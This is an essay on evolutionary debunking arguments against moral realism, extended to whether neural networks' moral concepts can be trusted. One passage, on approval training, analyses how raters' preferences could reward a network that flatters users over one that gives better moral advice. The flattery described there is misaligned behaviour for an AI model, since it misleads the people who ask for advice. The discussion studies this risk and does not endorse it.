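Joyce supports the last step with the example of John, who is so paranoid about Sally that he would think she was out to get him whatever she did. John is equally likely to hold this belief whether or not it is true, so his belief is no evidence about Sally. If the chance that she was plotting against him was 1% before we learned what he thought, it is still 1% afterwards. The example doesn't show that moral beliefs are false. Joyce argues for that conclusion with a version of Harman's argument that moral facts explain nothing we observe. The lecture notes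 object that Harman's argument, if it works at all, would work without the evolutionary story.

Sharon Street directs her argument at realism instead. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
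3. Either natural selection had no relation to these truths, or it had some relation to them.
4. If it had none, our values could match the truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of them are probably wrong.
5. If it had some, our ancestors must have reproduced more successfully because they grasped these truths, which is a poor scientific hypothesis.
6. So realists have no acceptable account of the relation, and we should reject realism.

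To support the first step, Street points out that people nearly everywhere think they have a reason to stay alive and special duties to their children. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called upon to kill other males' offspring, and females might not hold it against them.

Street compares the possibility in the fourth step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. A realist might answer that people can steer by reflecting on their values. Street replies that we can only test some values against others, and that natural selection has influenced all of them.

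The fifth step compares two explanations. On the tracking account, our ancestors judged that they should care for their children because this was true and knowing such truths was an advantage. On Street's adaptive link account, the judgement made them care for their children, so they left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. Her account needs no independent moral truths. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. A realist who thinks this favouritism is wrong cannot explain it as a perception of moral truth. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

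The evolutionary premise is also open to doubt. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculations, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions both her hypotheses and Joyce's on empirical and theoretical grounds. But Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, argues that evolution is not essential to the problem. If moral facts don't cause our moral beliefs, and our beliefs don't determine the facts, realists have to explain why the two match. They would have to explain this even if every moral belief came from upbringing.

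### From natural selection to a training objective

For neural networks, the premise about selection is not speculative, because engineers choose the loss function themselves. Suppose a network has a concept that sorts acts into wrong and permissible. One could argue:

1. Training shaped this concept only through its effect on the network's score.
2. The score depended on what people wrote or approved of, and would have been the same if they had written or approved of the same things but been mistaken about right and wrong.
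3. So the fact that training produced the concept is no evidence that the acts it picks out are wrong.

This argument is too quick, because the same reasoning would discredit the concept "tree". A network would also have learned "tree" in a world without trees if people there had written exactly the same things, but they would not have written them. The argument therefore depends on whether people would have made the same moral judgements if those judgements had been false, and the answer may differ between the two main training objectives.

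A network trained to predict text scores better when its concepts match what people write. It has to predict the words of bigots, saints and fictional murderers equally well, so it benefits from representing how their opinions differ. Training therefore explains why the network's concept of "wrong" matches people's use of the word. If there is a coincidence, it is in the match between what people call wrong and what *is* wrong, a problem the network inherits from the people whose writing it learned from.

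Training on human approval can add its own error. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for moral advice. They prefer the better answer in 900 pairs and a worse one that flatters the user in the other 100. A network that always chose the better answer would match the raters' choices 900 times, while one that chose whatever pleases raters would match them all 1,000 times. Training would favour the second network even if the raters' general moral principles were perfect, because raters judge individual answers and may not notice what is wrong with them.

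Street's adaptive link account fits a network trained on approval well, since its judgements are rewarded for the response they produce in somebody else. But approval training usually comes after training on text, and Yu and colleagues found moral concepts in models that had only learned to predict text. A model might therefore keep an accurate concept of honest advice while learning to give flattering answers, in which case its answers would be a poor guide to its concept.

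### How "tree" and "wrong" reach a network

The table follows one example of each concept from an event to a text-trained network.

| Stage | "Tree" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An oak stands beside a path | A man kicks a dog |
| Effect on a witness | Light from the oak reaches her eyes | She sees the kick, hears the dog yelp and feels angry |
| Judgement | "That is a tree" | "That was wrong" |
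| Text | She writes about the tree | She writes that the man did wrong |
| Training | The network predicts her words better if it has a concept of trees | The network predicts her words better if it has a concept of wrongness |

The two chains are alike from the judgement onwards, and both begin with something real, because the dog's pain is as real as the oak. The dispute is about how the event leads to the judgement. The oak is plainly one of the causes of the judgement about the tree. The kick, the yelp and the witness's feelings help cause the moral judgement, but philosophers disagree about whether the *wrongness* of the kick does too.

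Suppose the network's training text includes a witness's sentence calling an act wrong. Non-naturalists think that wrongness is a further fact that causes nothing, so on their view it did not help cause the witness to write that sentence. A naturalist may say that wrongness consists in something like needless suffering, in which case it was among the causes. The network's training cannot settle which view is right, because the witness would have written the same sentence either way.

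Approval training makes both chains longer, because the rater reads the model's description of an oak or a kick and may never have seen the oak or kick itself. A rater who knows little about trees may approve of a confident answer that calls an oak an elm. A botanist can correct that mistake by looking at the leaves, but it is less clear what someone could look at to correct a moral mistake that all the raters share.

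Street's own view removes the gap by making moral truth depend on people's attitudes. A network that predicted those attitudes well would then have learned much of what determines moral truth. But on one view of this kind, moral truth depends on what a person would judge after fully thinking things through, which most writers have not done, so the network would still not have learned all of it. Schechter adds that moral facts could depend on minds in many ways, and that someone who holds such a view still has to explain why the actual way makes most of our moral beliefs true.

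### One fact behind both the judgement and its truth

Two things can match even if neither causes the other, as two clocks do when someone sets them to the same time. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, uses this idea to defend moral truths that cause nothing. As Schechter explains the proposal, natural selection led our ancestors to think it good to behave in ways that promoted survival. Survival is usually good, so promoting it is usually good too. On this "third-factor" account, facts about what promotes survival therefore both cause our judgements and help make them true.

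In the dog example, the third factor could be the dog's pain, which causes the witness to condemn the kick and also makes the kick wrong. A network trained on her writing would then be right about the kick for a good reason, even if wrongness had no effect on her or on the network. In approval training, the third factor could be how much an answer helps the person who asked, if this makes the answer good and also causes raters to approve of it. But helpfulness could explain the raters' approval only in the 900 pairs where they preferred the better answer. In the other 100, flattery caused the approval without making the answer good.

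Critics object that third-factor accounts replace the coincidence between our beliefs and the moral truth with another one, that natural selection happened to favour something good. One can also invent such an account for almost any belief. Someone hypnotised into believing that collecting buttons is the highest good could reply that it is the highest good, and that the hypnosis luckily led them to see this.

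Schechter considers the strategy plausible anyway, because realists only have to explain how people could be reliable about morality. They don't have to prove this reliability from neutral premises, so they may use moral beliefs in the explanation. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing further to worry about, whether a certain basic claim about value is true or false. This may satisfy someone who already trusts their basic moral beliefs. But the button collector can give the same kind of explanation, so having one is not a reason to start trusting a concept whose origin is in doubt.

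### Did real facts about cooperation shape moral judgement?

Naturalists can avoid the coincidence. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) describes work suggesting that the human moral sense evolved mainly to promote cooperation in small groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Copp replies that being good is the same thing as being conducive to social cooperation. If he is right, an account of how natural selection led people to approve of what helps them cooperate is also an account of how it led them to recognise goodness. The tracking account also needs no additional facts, because biologists already use facts about cooperation in their explanations.

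Street thinks this reply only postpones the problem. Naturalists usually decide which natural property is goodness by relying on the moral judgements they find most certain, such as that Hitler was depraved. But natural selection influenced those judgements too. If creatures like lions had developed a moral theory, they might have identified goodness with something else. Street grants that natural selection could have made people good at detecting natural facts, but she sees no advantage in detecting which natural fact is identical to goodness.

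A naturalist can say that our word "good" refers to cooperation because cooperation shaped how we use it, and that the lions' word refers to something else. Street would not count this as realism, because neither species would be making a mistake. The dispute then returns to Moral Twin Earth.

The naturalist's reply supports a testable prediction about text-trained networks. If facts about cooperation and welfare shaped how people use moral words, a network's moral concept should follow those facts even in cases nobody has written about. But a close match would not by itself show that the concept is right about morality. Cooperation within a small group is compatible with cruelty to outsiders, so a concept that tracked exactly what natural selection favoured could be badly wrong about how to treat strangers.

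For approval training, the naturalist would have to show that raters' welfare and approval go together. Flattery is one exception, and harm to people who aren't raters is another.

### Could the beliefs easily have been false?

In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane considers two things that the history of a belief might reveal. It might show that the belief is not *sensitive*, meaning that we would still have held it if it had been false, or that it is not *safe*, meaning that we could easily have been wrong. He doubts that evolutionary history shows either about our most basic moral beliefs.

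Most philosophers think that a principle such as "it is wrong to hurt people for fun", if true, could not have been false, so on the standard theory belief in it automatically counts as sensitive. We could also have been wrong only by believing something else, which could not easily have happened if natural selection was bound to give us this belief. Clarke-Doane points out the irony that a stronger evolutionary explanation makes the belief seem safer, if it is true.

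He then proposes a principle he calls Modal Security, according to which information undermines a whole class of beliefs only if it gives us a reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. If he is right, we can't undermine our moral beliefs just by showing that moral facts play no part in explaining them.

In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke (2023) reply that we need moral beliefs to know that our moral beliefs are safe. For example, someone who thinks their belief that promises create obligations could not easily be wrong is assuming that promises do create obligations, here and in similar circumstances. If the debunking argument undermines that assumption, it also undermines the belief in safety. Schechter objects that Clarke-Doane's principle makes it too easy to defend any belief that people consider necessarily true and hard to avoid.

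A variation on an example that Korman and Locke discuss, in which a pill causes a belief, shows the difficulty. Suppose a pill always makes people believe that the billionth digit of pi is 7. If that digit is 7, it could not have been anything else, and nobody who took the pill could have believed anything else, so the belief would be sensitive and safe. Yet someone who learned that the pill was the only source of their belief should go back to thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that the digit is 7. Clarke-Doane could answer that a belief is safe only if the same method would not easily lead to mistakes about similar questions, and that forming beliefs by taking pills would. The question is then whether natural selection would easily have led creatures with a different way of life to moral mistakes, as Street's lions suggest.

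Researchers can study part of this question experimentally by retraining a network from different random weights, on different texts or with different raters. Li, Wichers and colleagues changed the values their models learned by changing the documents. If new raters lead to a different concept of "wrong", at least one of the two concepts must be mistaken, assuming that both are about the same property. If every set of raters leads to the same concept, that stability doesn't show that the concept tracks a real property, since the belief about pi was perfectly stable too.

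### Perception and mathematics were selected as well

Being selected for usefulness is not enough to discredit a concept. Natural selection also shaped our eyes and our ability to count, so by that standard we would have to give up the concepts "fire" and "two" as well as "wrong".

Street answers that any explanation of why it was useful to believe in fires has to mention fires, because a creature that failed to notice one might burn to death. She adds that not every truth is worth detecting. Most animals would gain nothing from sensing the lowest-frequency radio waves, and growing the sense organ would take energy. So a realist cannot assume that detecting moral truths must have been useful just because they are truths.

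Joyce gives a similar answer about mathematics. He thinks we cannot explain why it was useful to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that it is true. Clarke-Doane disagrees. Someone hiding in the bushes with one lion on the left and another on the right may walk out and get eaten if they think that one and one make zero. But the danger comes from there being a lion on the left and a different lion on the right, which is a fact about lions and not about numbers. The belief about numbers would be just as useful if numbers did not exist. Clarke-Doane concludes that debunking arguments undermine mathematics if they undermine morality. Schechter notes that even logic faces a similar challenge, and infers that there must be some way to meet it.

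Perception raises a deeper version of the worry. If we set aside everything we have learned by perception, we have no reason to think our senses are reliable, because most possible sense organs would mislead their owners. Biologists can explain how eyes work and why accurate ones evolved, but they learned this by using their eyes. The philosopher Selim Berker compares this to a history book of unknown origin, which we have no reason to trust just because it contains a story about how carefully people checked books like it.

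Unlike with the book, we can use perception to find its own mistakes. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, and someone who mistakes a glass door for an open one will find out by walking into it. These checks answer a debunker who accepts that there is a physical world but doubts one concept, because they could have counted against the concept whatever anyone believed. They don't refute a sceptic who doubts all the senses at once.

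For the same reason, predictive success is usually a good answer to someone who argues that the way the concept "tree" was selected undercuts trust in it. Selection explains why we have concepts that work, as van Fraassen argued about theories, but we have to mention trees to explain why this one works. Researchers could test a network that learned the concept from photographs and captions by having it predict where laser measurements will find trunks in a forest that nobody has described. If there were no trunks there, its predictions would fail, even if they matched what people write.

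Researchers usually test a network's concept of "wrong" by checking whether it can predict what new raters will condemn, how a jury will vote or what somebody will write about a scandal. All of these depend on people's moral judgements, so the network would do equally well if the judgements were false. A moral realist and a debunker therefore expect the same results, and even perfect accuracy wouldn't support one view over the other.

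A naturalist may be able to devise a better test by checking whether a network's concept of injustice predicts unrest better than people's opinions about justice do. Railton's theory suggests it could, and if it did, the network would have picked up something besides opinion. Street would still ask why we should call that thing injustice. A non-naturalist cannot use this test, because moral facts that cause nothing would not affect any prediction.
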